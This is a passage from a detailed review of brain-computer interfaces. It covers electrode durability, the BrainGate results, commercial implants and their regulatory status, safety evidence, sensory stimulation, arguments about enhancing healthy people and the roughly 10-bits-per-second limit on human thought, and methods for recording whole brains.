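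Meanwhile, the electrode itself corrodes. Bjånes and colleagues compared electrodes in different states of decay and proposed that the damage starts with holes or hairline cracks in the metal near the base of the tip. In their account, fluid then gets in and dissolves the silicon underneath, and the metal detaches and peels off in flakes. The most damaged needles had lost nearly all their metal or much of their silicon. The insulation also cracks, which exposes more of the needle to the tissue. This lowers the impedance, and it also lowers the noise because the contact averages voltage over a larger area.

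Movement causes a different problem because the brain shifts slightly with every heartbeat and breath, while the wires keep a stiff array from moving with it. Small shifts irritate the tissue and bring different neurons within range, so a decoder trained a week earlier becomes less accurate. A large shift can pull contacts out of the cortex, causing many channels to fail at once.

### Twenty years of BrainGate recordings

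Until recently, nearly every report on human implants described one or two people, so nobody knew whether the famous demonstrations were typical. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) reviewed the recordings of the first 14 people in the BrainGate trials, who enrolled between 2004 and 2019 and had 20 arrays in total. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in November 2026 as *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026). It covers 2,289 recording sessions and up to 7.3 years with an implant.

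The researchers counted an electrode as working if it picked up at least two spikes a second. On average, 35.6% did. The share fell from 41% in the first three months of recording to 34% in the last three, a loss of about a sixth of the working electrodes. Participants stayed in the study for 2.8 years on average, so the share fell by about 2.5 percentage points a year. If it kept falling at that rate, the average array would have no working electrodes left after about 16 years. This extrapolation is crude because nobody knows whether the decline later levels off or speeds up.

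These results are much better than those from the monkey experiments that provided much of the support for the objection. More than half of the human arrays kept at least 20% of their electrodes working over the first three years, compared with fewer than 15% of arrays in an earlier monkey study. Hahn and colleagues do not know why the human arrays did better.

Individual arrays varied widely around the average, and some of the failures had little to do with brain tissue. One woman's array lost channels after she knocked its socket against her headboard on day 181. Another participant's array recovered sharply after a repair to the socket with conductive epoxy, which means that many of its electrodes had not failed. A third array never recorded much, probably because tension on its wires during surgery left the tips on top of the cortex instead of inside it.

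A count of working electrodes doesn't tell users whether the cursor will go where they want. Hahn and colleagues therefore measured how well a simple decoder could recover the direction of an intended movement. The decoder's output for each attempt is an arrow, which they split into a part pointing at the target and an error:

decoding signal-to-noise ratio = size of the part pointing at the target ÷ size of the error

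At a ratio of 1, the error is as large as the signal. Eleven of the 14 arrays tested stayed above 1 throughout, and on average the ratio rose slightly over the years. Able-bodied volunteers had a ratio of 6.29 on their first push of an ordinary computer mouse. The typical array reached about a third of that, and the best three reached just over 70%.

Decoding continued to work well as electrodes failed, partly because an electrode that no longer detects separate spikes can still pick up the combined faint activity of many neurons. One participant's array had few working electrodes by the official count but still decoded well. The spikes and the background noise had also shrunk at about the same rate, so the spikes stood out as clearly as before.

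The figure of 11 in 14 may be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers lacked suitable recordings from the first five participants, who include two of the three whose arrays lost electrodes steeply in the first year. But people can keep useful control after a steep loss. The woman who hit her headboard, the subject of *Neural control of cursor trajectory and click by a human with tetraplegia* (2011), was still moving and clicking a cursor 1,000 days after surgery.

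Adding electrodes brings diminishing returns, because the ratio grows with the logarithm of their number. If going from 48 electrodes to 96 adds 0.3 to an array's ratio, going from 96 to 192 adds only another 0.3, and going from 96 to 1,024 adds about 1. The researchers project that the best arrays would come close to a computer mouse at around a thousand electrodes, while a poor one would need many orders of magnitude more. They list disease, exact placement, surgical technique, manufacturing and scarring as possible reasons for the difference, but cannot yet say which matter. A surgeon can therefore tell a patient the average result, but cannot predict whether that patient's array will perform like the best three or like the three that failed.

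### Corroded electrodes that still work

Bjånes and colleagues took electron-microscope pictures of 980 electrodes from eleven arrays. Ten of the arrays had been implanted in three paralysed people for 956 to 2,130 days before surgeons removed them, and one had never been used. Six experts scored each electrode from 1 (intact) to 4 (severely damaged) on five kinds of damage, such as loss of metal from the tip and cracks in the insulation. The researchers then compared the scores with the last recordings before removal.

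The unused array was nearly perfect, and most kinds of damage were worse on the arrays that had spent longer in the brain. Many badly damaged electrodes still worked. Of 389 platinum electrodes implanted for about 2,000 days, 150 had severe damage of at least one kind, and 45 of those still gave good signals. Among the platinum electrodes implanted for 956 days, 53 of the 94 with severe damage (56%) gave good signals, compared with 34% of all the connected electrodes in that group. Corrosion presumably didn't improve the signals, since one array in the group happened to have both the most damage and relatively good signals. Even so, given these numbers, corrosion is unlikely to have been the main limit on those recordings. The researchers suggest that a very small patch of surviving metal may be enough, though they also point out that they could not see the back of each needle with the microscope.

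Using iridium oxide instead of platinum on the contacts might extend an implant's life. In the one participant who had both types, 67 of 96 contacts coated with iridium oxide recorded well, compared with 97 of 288 platinum ones, even though the iridium oxide had suffered more damage. However, all the iridium oxide arrays were in the sensory cortex and all the platinum ones were in the motor cortex, so location may explain some of the difference.

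The study could not compare the effects of corrosion and scarring, because the surgeons rightly did not remove the healthy tissue around the arrays. In its most encouraging result, 64 of 96 electrodes on one array could still record spikes after almost six years. *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans* reports on five other people, who have had arrays for 2 to 10 years in a trial of electrical stimulation.

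### Threads, surface grids and blood vessels

Much of the trouble comes from pushing stiff needles into soft brain tissue and tethering them to the skull, so several companies have redesigned the needles or built implants without them.

Neuralink's implant uses flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the cortex. The threads bend with the brain, which should reduce the strain, but they also have less to hold them in place. Noland Arbaugh, the first participant, received the implant in January 2024. Over the next few weeks, many of the threads slipped out of his cortex (about 85%, according to press reports), and his control of the computer cursor got worse. Neuralink left the implant in place and made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons. In May 2024, the company reported that Arbaugh's performance had passed its original level. For the second participant,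 Neuralink reduced the movement of the brain during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface, and it reported no thread retraction in the first weeks.

The new software worked around Arbaugh's lost threads, and the new surgery was an attempt to fix the underlying problem. One more patient and a few weeks were not enough to show that it had worked. Early success is also a poor guide to durability. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes a patient who controlled a computer by thought on the day of surgery, but Arbaugh's difficulties took weeks to appear.

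Paradromics uses stiff electrodes but makes them thinner than a hair. Angle, its chief executive, rejects the common assumption that a BCI must trade performance for stability. "Entire companies have been based on that premise," he said. In October, Paradromics (2026) offered as evidence four years of stable recordings from two sheep and nearly two years from another six. The company reports that spikes stayed clearly distinguishable from noise and that the arrays did not move, but not how many electrodes kept working. In the BrainGate arrays, the ratio of spikes to noise stayed constant while electrodes were failing, so a stable ratio cannot rule out such losses.

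Surface grids avoid piercing the brain. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that rests on the cortex, and ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026) reports that a fully implantable version is still in development. The Shanghai company NeuroXess has a flexible implant that goes under the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. Surface contacts cause less injury, but each one averages the activity of thousands of neurons. This averaged signal is enough to tell a few spoken commands apart, but Bennett's and Harrell's large-vocabulary results came from needle electrodes.

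Synchron implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors pass a mesh tube carrying electrodes up through a vein in the neck and into a large vein beside the motor cortex. The vein's wall grows over the mesh and anchors it, so tissue growth helps. But the wall also separates the electrodes from the neurons, so the signal is coarse and best suited to clicks and menu choices. Doctors also have to watch for blockage of the vein. Synchron reported in 2024 that none of the six people in its US study had died or become permanently more disabled because of the device within a year.

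### What regulators have approved

A new implant normally goes through an early feasibility study, to test in a few volunteers whether it is safe and works at all, and then a larger pivotal trial, on which a regulator can base a decision. In June 2026, Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* described the leading companies as about to move from the first stage to the second.

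Neuralink announced on 25 November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. More than 30 people had already received its implant, and people with ALS may be eligible for the trial. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the study. The clearance lets Neuralink run the trial but not sell the device, and even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives the planned follow-up as 24 months, which is shorter than the average in the BrainGate analysis. Many people with ALS also die within a few years of diagnosis, so the trial can test whether the implant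 helps them but will reveal little about how it performs after twenty years.

One regulator, China's National Medical Products Administration, has approved an implanted BCI for sale. On 13 March 2026, it registered NEO, a coin-sized device from the Shanghai company Neuracle, in what Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* calls a world first. NEO detects when the user intends to grasp and drives a glove that closes the hand. Users must be between 18 and 60, with partial paralysis from a neck injury and some remaining movement in the upper arms, according to Isaacs-Thomas (2026) in the Society for Neuroscience's BrainFacts. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that the clinical validation covered 32 cases. Liu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that the first commercial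 patient, whose hands had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier, had the operation in Shanghai on 13 July.

NEO is a poor test of whether electrodes can survive in brain tissue, because its eight sensors sit outside the dura (The Next Web, 2026). Paradromics, a competitor with an obvious interest, correctly makes the same point about the anatomy in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.* Reuters explained the term "invasive" as meaning electrodes inserted directly into the brain, but NEO has no electrodes there. Neuracle avoided the problem of scarring around needles by settling for a signal that can open and close a hand.

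The table shows where the main devices stood in early December 2026.

| Device | Position of the electrodes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Neuracle NEO | On the dura | On sale in China |
| Neuralink N1 | Flexible threads in the cortex | US pivotal trial cleared to begin |
| Paradromics Connexus | Fine wires in the cortex | US early feasibility study under way |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein beside the motor cortex | Early feasibility results reported |
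| Precision Layer 7 | On the surface of the cortex | FDA clearance in 2025 for use of up to 30 days; permanent version in development |
| NeuroXess | Under the dura | Fast-track review in China |
| Utah arrays in BrainGate2 | Needles in the cortex | Research trial |

*China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reported in July that NeuroXess's implant had entered the fast track. This speeds up the review but is not an approval either, and the company still has to complete trials at several hospitals.

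### Why the safety record is still thin

The best safety evidence again comes from BrainGate. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 adults who had implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. The participants had 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. The most common event overall was skin irritation around the socket. There were no infections inside the skull, and the device caused no deaths or permanent disabilities.

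That is reassuring, but 14 people are too few to rule out uncommon harms. If an implant gave each person a 19% chance of a brain infection, a group of 14 would still have no cases about one time in twenty. With 30 people, the same calculation allows a risk of up to about 9.5%. Groups this small cannot show whether the real risk is 9% or 0.9%, a difference that would matter to a surgeon.

The studies are also less independent than they look. Rubin and colleagues' 14 participants are the same 14 whose recordings Hahn and colleagues analysed, and they include the woman in the 2011 cursor study, so three encouraging papers describe the same patient. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026), a review published in October, lists several reasons why nobody can yet compare the safety of needles, surface grids and devices in veins: small and overlapping groups,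 patchy long-term monitoring, a shortage of data from removed implants, and rates that studies calculate differently.

A single complication can be reported at several different rates. Mass General, one of the BrainGate hospitals, describes a participant who developed a prolonged, treatment-resistant seizure 18 months into the trial. The seizures had stopped by the fourth day in hospital, and the participant returned to the research about four months later. Whatever the cause, that is one case in 14 people (7%), one in 20 arrays (5%), or three per 100 years of implantation. All three rates are correct, so a company could report whichever compared best with a rival's.

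Tu concludes that no type of implanted BCI should yet count as generally safe, and proposes that every trial collect the same basic data from before surgery until the end of use, with a registry to follow people afterwards. Tu also includes in the safety record the loss of functions that people have come to depend on. If Harrell's arrays stopped working, he would either lose his fluent speech or have another operation. Stephen Ryu, a neurosurgeon and Paradromics' chief medical officer, regards durability as a safety issue because every replacement exposes the patient to the risks of brain surgery again.

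## Sending information into the brain, and interfaces for healthy people

Harrell's implant only records brain activity. Restoring touch or sight requires sending signals into the brain, and the old objection that nobody knows the brain's code is much stronger here. A decoder can learn from labelled examples, but engineers who build a stimulator have to produce a pattern themselves, and the brain may not be able to interpret it.

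Trial and error can't replace the missing knowledge. If each of 100 electrodes is either on or off, there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, even without varying the strength or timing of the pulses. Only the person with the implant can say what a pattern feels like, and each answer takes several seconds.

Electrodes also stimulate the brain imprecisely. The current spreads from the tip and sets off the cells around it, along with passing fibres that belong to cells farther away. Neighbouring neurons often have different functions. In the visual cortex, one may respond to vertical edges and the next to slanted ones, and some excite the cells they connect to while others inhibit them. In ordinary vision they fire at different moments, but a pulse makes many of them fire at once. A decoder that reads brain activity can use such mixed signals as long as some feature of the mixture varies with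 what the person intends. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said in October 2026 that writing to the brain is a bigger problem than reading it, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*.

Engineers know that the areas of cortex that handle touch and sight form maps, in which neighbouring patches of skin, or neighbouring parts of the view, correspond to neighbouring patches of cortex. They can therefore largely control where a person feels or sees something by choosing where to stimulate, but controlling what the person feels or sees there is much harder.

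### Touch

The brain's map of the hand survives a spinal cord injury, even though signals from the hand no longer reach it. *Intracortical microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex* reports on one person with a long-standing injury. Pulses to the hand area produced sensations that seemed to come from particular places on the hand, in the order the map predicts, and many of them felt natural in some respects. Animal experiments could not have shown that the sensations felt natural, because a monkey can report that it felt something but not what it felt like.

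Designers of robotic hands can connect a pressure sensor in each finger to an electrode that produces a feeling in the user's matching finger, with a firmer grip producing a stronger current. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues in which this kind of feedback roughly halved the time a paralysed man needed to grasp and move objects with a robotic arm.

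A stronger current generally feels more intense, but the effects of pulse frequency are less predictable. *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex* found that raising the frequency made the sensation stronger at some electrodes and weaker at others, and also changed the kind of sensation. The researchers suspect these differences reflect how the sensory cortex is organised. For now, someone has to test each electrode and ask the participant what they feel.

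The best evidence that the effect lasts comes from *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*. Its five participants, all with spinal cord injuries, each had two arrays in the hand area for between 2 and 10 years, and they received more than 168 million pulses. The participant with the ten-year-old implant could still feel the stimulation. The news site Cumberlink reported no serious adverse events. Tu's safety review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, adds that on 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped. Most lasted less than ten seconds, and the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes. None hurt or needed treatment.

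However, the weakest current that participants could detect rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year, which would add up to about 37 microamps in a decade if that rate continued. Engineers cannot keep increasing the current to compensate, because too much damages tissue. Kim, Callier and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity to microstimulation of somatosensory cortex distributed over multiple electrodes*, had already pointed out that the safe limit restricts the range of sensations an electrode can produce. A rising threshold narrows that range further by raising its lower end. The researchers tested in monkeys whether spreading the current over several electrodes would help.

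The participants also used the stimulation far less than they would use a working hand. Tu reports a total of 623 hours over 27 years of implantation, an average of less than four minutes a day. Researchers monitored the sessions closely and had rules for stopping them. Someone with a prosthetic hand would want feeling in it all day, and these results cannot establish that so much stimulation is safe.

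### Vision

A pulse in the visual cortex makes a person see a phosphene, a small spot or flash of light. In a cortical visual prosthesis, a camera films the scene, a processor reduces it to a few features, and a transmitter sends the implant instructions on which electrodes to pulse. The system bypasses the eye and the optic nerve, so it could help people who have lost both.

On 29 October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced the third successful implantation of the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis, which the Illinois Institute of Technology has spent almost thirty years developing. Its makers compare seeing with it to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. Users cannot recognise faces, read or watch television with it, and still need a cane or guide dog, according to *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026).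 The aim is to give them enough vision to do some tasks by sight.

The first recipient, in 2022, received 25 small stimulators with 400 electrodes in all. If each electrode produced a separate point of light, the picture would have 20 by 20 points, whereas about a million nerve fibres leave a healthy eye. The actual picture is worse, because phosphenes vary in size and those from neighbouring electrodes can merge. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues reported that people did not see a letter when electrodes arranged in its shape fired together. They could recognise it when the electrodes fired one after another, like a finger tracing the letter on someone's palm. The researchers had to find a pattern of stimulation that the visual cortex could interpret, which adding electrodes alone would not have achieved.

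Neuralink's visual implant, Blindsight, works on the same principle. In June 2025 Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, said that the first human implants would follow in six to twelve months, but by October 2026 the company had reported none, according to AI Shift News. In November Musk said that the device was ready from an engineering standpoint and blamed the wait on regulators (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*). In early December he again said that the first implant was coming "soon" (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*). The FDA has given Blindsight its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the review but does not mean that the device has proved safe or effective (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

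Musk has also promised that Blindsight will work for people who have never seen, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. They are probably the hardest patients to help. In people born blind, the part of the brain that would normally process vision also processes sentences, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception. An implant there would stimulate tissue that has never processed visual input and has partly taken on other functions.

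Implants in the eye are further along. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Science Corp received approval in July 2026 to sell a retinal implant in Europe. A retinal implant has an easier task than a cortical one because the surviving cells of the retina, the optic nerve and the visual cortex can do most of the interpretation. Because it relies on them, it cannot help someone whose optic nerve no longer works.

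### Bostrom's case against enhancing healthy people

A totally blind person might reasonably have brain surgery to gain vision as patchy as the view through a colander, but such vision would be worthless to a sighted person. To enhance a healthy person, an interface would have to do better than working eyes, ears and hands aided by a phone, rather than just catch up with what other people can already do. Progress in restoring abilities is therefore weak evidence about enhancement.

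The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case against using brain implants to enhance healthy people in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary, the relevant chapter considers brain-computer interfaces as one of several possible routes to superintelligence, along with biological enhancement and better-organised networks of people. Bostrom's first objection was that surgery is risky, since implants can cause infections and bleeding, and electrodes can move. He also cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Severely disabled people may accept such risks, but healthy people would need a very large benefit to justify them.

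Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, argues that he may have been too hasty, because the risks might not always be so high. That is fair, since the objection depends on the state of surgery, not on anything permanent about brains. But the safety studies so far are too small to reassure healthy people.

Bostrom's second objection, which would hold even if the surgery were perfectly safe, is that a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could use it. Upgrading the rest of the brain would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could do that could build it outside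 the skull.

Some people who favour implants answer that speed and convenience matter too. Typing a question takes seconds, while an implant might pick it up as it forms and return an answer at once. They also point to chess, where for some years a person working with a program could beat the best programs playing alone. Those teams used a keyboard and a screen, so their success is evidence for working with computers but not for implants. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

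The third objection is that brains have no common format for concepts, whereas computers can exchange files because they share formats. Which neurons come to represent "grandmother" or "inflation" depends on each person's genes and experiences, and on a good deal of chance. Nobody could therefore copy a thought from one brain to another by matching neuron to neuron. People get round this by putting thoughts into words, which they have all learned to interpret. An implant that translated thoughts directly would have to interpret the representations in both brains, and Bostrom thought building one would probably be as hard as building AGI.

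The most interesting reply is that brains adapt to new inputs, so the implant does not have to interpret anything. Cochlear implants work partly for this reason. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a classic experiment in which blind people learned to see through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. Perhaps a brain could also learn to use a stream of data from a computer.

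Bostrom anticipated this reply. He argued that if the brain can learn to find meaning in an unfamiliar stream of signals, we can show it the stream on a screen or play it as sound, without surgery. The camera experiment supports Bostrom as much as his critics, because its participants learned through intact skin. They also learned from a picture of the world that changed in regular ways when the camera moved, and learning to receive somebody else's finished concepts may be a very different task.

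### Ten bits a second

Musk wants implants in healthy people because he thinks fingers are too slow to keep up with thought. "We have a bandwidth problem," he says. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that thought is slow too. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at roughly 10 bits a second.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. When some options are more likely than others, the average information in a choice is

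H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a. Predictable actions therefore count for little. Zheng and Meister also ignore differences that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys, because otherwise the answer would depend on how finely someone measured the movements.

An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when typing random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

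Finger speed doesn't seem to explain the low rate, because the rate is also low in tasks that don't need fast fingers. Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. Across all the activities in their review, the estimates run from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so 10 is only a rough figure.

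Zheng and Meister calculate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, about a hundred million times as much information as a person acts on. They acknowledge that nobody knows why the brain discards so much.

### What the limit means for speech

Assuming again that a word has five characters and a character carries one bit, a word carries about 5 bits. Multiplying this by words a minute and dividing by 60 gives 4.7 bits a second for Harrell's everyday speech. The table uses the same calculation for other ways of communicating and counts every word as correct, which slightly overstates the implants' rates.

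| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Harrell's speech implant, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Bennett's speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |

A study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits a second. This is higher than the rate calculated here because it measures information in the sounds, which includes much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites both this figure and a separate estimate of about 13 bits a second at the level of words, which matches the calculation. Zheng and Meister think estimates of this kind are reliable to within a factor of two.

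Progress in restoring speech is encouraging. Harrell's implant has raised his speaking rate from about a twenty-fifth of the ordinary rate to about a third. He needs a further threefold improvement, and that target is fixed because he only has to keep up with other people. Large implants are still useful despite the low limit. Harrell's decoder takes in tens of thousands of measurements for every five bits or so that it produces. Jiang explains that it needs this much input because the few bits that matter are buried in noisy activity spread over many cells, so recording more of that activity makes the output more accurate even if the person speaks no faster.

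The prospects for communicating faster than ordinary speech are much worse. If people form thoughts at about the rate they can say them, most of a faster channel's extra capacity will go unused. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

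People can take in language faster than they speak it, so there is some room for improvement in sending language into the brain, though ordinary reading already provides this advantage. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second. That may be too high, because *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives a typical speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits a second at 5 bits a word.

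### Does the figure leave too much out?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight", and conscious tasks are the ones that matter for Musk's proposal.

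Paradromics, which sells the idea of high-capacity implants, tried to put a number on movement. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* takes 14 groups of joints, gives each 10 possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

This calculation assumes that, ten times a second, every combination of joint positions is equally likely. Real joints move smoothly and together, so their current positions largely predict their positions a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister warned against the same mistake with typing, where counting the keys on the keyboard greatly overestimates the information in English. So 465 is at best an upper limit on what this simplified body could do.

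Paradromics has a better argument about what patients want. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe the scene to a blind person, and that a paralysed person who can speak could direct a robot with a few words. Both would work, but hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not like seeing it, and telling a robot to play golf is not like playing. A person may value an experience that contains far more detail than they could report or act on. This is a good reason to build richer implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but not for healthy people, who already have the experience. Paradromics' chief executive, Angle, accepts the basic finding, and his paper *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a consistent bottleneck below 50 bits a second.

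Jiang identifies a gap in the argument. Every measurement comes from people using their bodies to do set tasks, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour, and an implant might one day tap it. The memory and cube tests count against this but cannot rule it out. Jiang adds that even if such a stream exists, the brain prepares many words and actions that the person then rejects, so an implant that sent them all out would be faster without conveying more of what the person meant. If the user had to approve each one, the rate of approval would become the new limit.

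### Why nobody can upload a skill

Jiang rejects enthusiasts' hope that implants will install abilities such as piano playing directly, arguing that a skill depends on the body that learned it. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors. Replaying it in another person would send commands tuned to the wrong body. Someone learning to ride a bicycle has to make errors, feel them and correct them until brain, body and bicycle work together. Stimulation might speed this up by giving better feedback or by making the brain more ready to change, but the learner would still have to practise.

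Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or memories, which do not depend on the body in the same way. An electrode is badly suited to that as well, because it makes cells fire, whereas neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses. To write a particular memory, an engineer would need to know which synapses to change in a given person's brain and have a tool that could change them without disturbing the rest.

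## Recording activity and mapping wiring across a whole brain

Harrell's implant picks up signals from a few small patches of cortex. To copy a brain, or to find the synapses that hold a memory, researchers would need to know what nearly every neuron does and which others it connects to. Kurzweil expected better instruments to supply that data soon, and Cannon's idea of copying brains without understanding them depends entirely on having it.

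Mapping the wiring of whole brains has advanced much further than recording their activity. In 2026, two teams published wiring maps covering nearly all of a fruit fly's central nervous system, and a map of a mouse brain now looks possible, though very expensive. Nobody has recorded every neuron at once, even in a worm that has only about 300 of them, and in mammals some of the obstacles are physical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews both kinds of data. It concludes that a shortage of data is a more fundamental limit than a shortage of computing power on brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce the internal causes of a brain's activity as well as its outputs.

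### Electrodes, calcium and voltage

Scalp electrodes and MRI scanners cannot pick out individual neurons. Researchers have to get inside the skull to do that, and they have three main methods.

Electrical probes detect spikes directly. The probe most neuroscientists use, Neuropixels, is a thin needle with hundreds of recording sites along its length. It times spikes to the millisecond, but only in neurons close to the needle, and inserting enough needles to record the whole brain would destroy it.

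Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then film the glow with a microscope through a window fitted in the animal's skull. The glow rises and fades more slowly than the spike. With one widely used version of the protein, it takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and another 150 to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Newer proteins respond in a few milliseconds, but a microscope scanning a volume of tissue typically images each neuron only one to five times a second.

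Voltage imaging uses proteins or dyes that respond to the voltage across a cell's membrane, so it can show individual spikes. But the signal is faint, because only the thin membrane glows and a typical voltage change alters its brightness by 2 to 50%, compared with more than 1,000% for the best calcium signals. Researchers therefore have to shine strong light on the tissue, which damages the cells.

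| Method | Most neurons at once | Speed | Length of a recording | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical probes | A few thousand | Milliseconds | Hours; months or years with some implants | Samples only the tissue beside the probe |
| Calcium imaging | About a million, in mouse cortex | Usually 1 to 30 images a second | Hours, repeated over months | Misses many individual spikes |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands, in young zebrafish | Hundreds of images a second | Minutes | Faint signal and damage from light |

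Improving one column of the table usually makes another worse. Many laser microscopes scan one point after another, so filming more neurons means spending less time on each or returning to it less often. Spending less time on a neuron collects less light, which makes the measurement noisier. A stronger laser would help, but it heats the tissue and bleaches the glowing protein. Letting the animal move also reduces the number of neurons researchers can film. They can film about a million neurons six to ten times a second in a mouse whose head is clamped in place, but only about a thousand in a mouse that runs about with a miniature microscope on its head.

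All three methods also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Hundreds of substances can change how neurons respond to one another, sometimes for minutes or hours. Researchers have validated glowing sensors for only about 12 to 15 of them.

### How much of a brain anyone has recorded

To compare such different methods, Zanichelli and colleagues use a simple measure:

data rate = neurons recorded at once × samples per second (counting at most 200)

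Imaging a million neurons ten times a second gives 10 million samples a second. A probe that records 1,000 neurons with millisecond precision counts as 200,000 samples a second.

By this measure, recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating brains. That is a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Doubling every year, as Kurzweil reported for scanning resolution, would have produced a gain of about 130,000-fold over the same period, but he was measuring something different, so the comparison is rough. The data rate also ignores how long a recording lasts and how noisy it is, so the amount of usable data has not necessarily grown a hundredfold.

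A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a complete recording would need 14 billion samples a second. The best recordings include about 1.4% of the neurons but sample each one slowly, so they produce less than 0.1% of that data.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as covering the whole brain if it includes more than 90% of the neurons. No recording of any animal has reached that threshold, even without resolving single spikes. The closest is of the larval zebrafish, at about 80%. The fish is small and transparent, and researchers can hold it still under a microscope. In the worm *C. elegans*, the record is about 50%.

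The worm's figure is surprising because its neurons would produce so little data. At 200 samples a second each, its 300 neurons would produce 60,000 samples a second, less than a third of what one probe already delivers in a mouse. But the worm's movement makes its neurons hard to record. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body twists into shapes no current tracking program can follow. When the worm moves freely, researchers record less than a third of its neurons.

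A recording method that works in one species can be hard to use in another. Some animals lack the genetic tools for making neurons glow, some cannot tolerate being held still, and others have neurons too deep to image with a microscope. The number of neurons recorded can therefore rise steadily while the 300 neurons of a particular worm still cannot be recorded.

### How researchers make a connectome

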